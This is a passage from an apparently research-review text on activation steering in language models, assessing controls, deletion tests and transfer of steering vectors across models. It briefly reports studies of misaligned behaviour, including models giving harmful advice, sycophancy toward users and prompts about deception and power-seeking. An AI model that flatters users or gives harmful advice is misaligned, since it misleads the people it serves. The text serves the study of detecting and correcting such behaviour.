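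The study has other limitations. Its models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed used the same 115 prompts to extract the directions, fit the maps and measure the steering, and 15 of them are coding requests, where code is a reasonable answer. Generating the answers again without steering moved Llama's count from 72 to 83, so the smallest mapped effect, 13, is only slightly larger than the variation between unsteered runs. In a separate test on 12 new prompts, spillover fell in every model, for example from 9 to 3 in Qwen, but most of those prompts concern the same subjects as the original set, such as deception and power-seeking.

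The measure counts code, whether or not the answer is harmful, so a trained model that gives harmful advice in plain prose scores as well behaved. The experiment therefore does not show that subtracting the direction makes a model less misaligned. Syed also subtracted the direction only at the last prompt token. At the last layer, this can directly change only the model's first word, so any later change in the answer comes from that word. Much of the reduction in code may come from making the model open with prose, which many directions could do.

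### An effect that disappeared on new data

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports a finding that passed a random-direction control but was still wrong. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times and sorted the wrong answers into three kinds. Some lacked a fact, some reasoned badly from correct facts, and some were "overthinking", in which the model usually answers the question correctly but a long chain of reasoning leads it to a wrong answer. For each kind, Liu computed the mean difference between correct and wrong answers.

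A classifier identified the kind of error from the activations 51.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When Liu deleted the three directions from the activations, accuracy fell to 25.8%. Deleting random directions changed nothing. These results might suggest that the three directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, hold the information about errors.

Liu then computed the directions on one part of the data and deleted them from another. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so the classifier did not need those directions, which had fitted the particular texts they were computed from.

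The drop below chance was already suspicious, since a classifier with no information should score about 33%. Deleting the mean differences makes the class averages equal over the fitting texts as a whole. If a small difference remains in one part of those texts, the rest must have the opposite difference, so a classifier trained on the first part and tested on the rest will be systematically wrong. The random control could not reveal this, because deleting a random direction almost never changes anything.

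Steering with the error directions did not reliably raise accuracy on 1,273 test questions in any of 29 combinations of method, layer and strength, although it changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined closely. The same steering code worked on a behaviour known to be steerable, so a programming fault is unlikely.

One of Liu's effects did pass a random control. Deleting the overthinking direction while the model answered lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, with 131 wrong answers becoming right and 177 right answers becoming wrong. Ten random deletions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average, so the harm seems specific to the direction. The direction probably overlaps with something the model needs in order to reason, and its label describes only the contrast Liu used to find it. Ten random deletions are also a small sample, and Liu's p-value of below 0.02 seems to depend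 on assuming that random effects follow a normal distribution.

### Beating every control with the wrong concept

Matched controls show that the direction matters, but not what it means. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions about whether some conduct was taboo, normal or expected, always labelled A, B and C in that order. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that represents "expected" should now favour whichever letter means expected, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

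The vectors mostly kept favouring C when the letters were assigned to different meanings. With the original assignment, they moved the answer margin by 4.63 after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. Under five other assignments, they moved it towards the original letter by between 3.00 and 4.13, and towards the intended meaning by between −0.97 and 2.18. When Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, the vectors favoured the identifier in the same position, so those that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3.

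A dataset of moral judgements gave the opposite result, and the vectors followed the meaning, so the problem depends on the task. It matters for transfer studies that use multiple-choice questions, because two models could share little more than a representation of the second option and a mapped vector would still beat every random, orthogonal and shuffled control. Reassigning the answer letters when testing the target model would reveal this.

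Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their sycophancy vector and one for a DeepSeek model. They turned each of 64 facts into two prompts, one where the user states the fact correctly and one where the user gets it wrong. They scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three of them fell when the user was right. A vector that makes a model contradict people would produce this pattern, and it would look like a success in a test using only mistaken users.

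Steering strength can also change what a vector does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. These vectors were optimised, and a mean difference may behave more simply. Even so, a control run at one strength supports a claim only about that strength.

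### Deleting the direction

Steering shows that a direction can change a behaviour, but the model might not use that direction when it produces the behaviour unaided. A necessity check deletes the direction from the activations at every token and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common. In one trial on a Llama 3 model, a mean difference and a logistic-regression direction both detected and steered sycophancy well, but only the mean difference measurably reduced sycophancy when deleted.

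That trial, by an independent researcher, covered two behaviours in four model families and turned the check into a procedure:

1. Compute the mean difference from labelled activations.
2. Remove the axis along which activations vary most within a class, adjust for the remaining spread, and compute the mean difference again.
3. Take the cosine between the two versions. Use the first if it is at least 0.80, and the second otherwise.
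4. Delete the chosen direction at every token, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in how often the behaviour appears.
5. Accept the direction if the interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero, and raise an alarm otherwise.

The second step guards against confounds, such as formality, that vary a lot within each class. If a confound dominates the mean difference, deleting that direction mostly removes the confound and leaves the behaviour in place. A low cosine between the two versions is a sign that this has happened.

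In 22 test cases, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and raised an alarm in the other five. This perfect score is limited evidence, because the researcher set the 0.80 threshold after seeing the same cases. Any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same choices, though. The last step also runs the same deletion test that decides whether a direction works, so the alarms are not predictions. Tests on new models could prove only one part of the procedure wrong, the choice between the two versions of the mean difference.

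Even if deleting a direction reduces the behaviour, the other controls are still needed, because deleting a direction that the model uses for many things will also do this. Liu's overthinking direction shows how this can look, since its effect was specific but the answers got worse. A failed necessity check is ambiguous too, since later layers may rebuild what was deleted. For a mapped direction, it is informative to compare the effect of deleting it with the effect of deleting the target model's own direction at the same layer. If deleting the target's own direction suppresses the behaviour and deleting the mapped one does not, the map has transferred a way to steer the model, but not the component the model uses.
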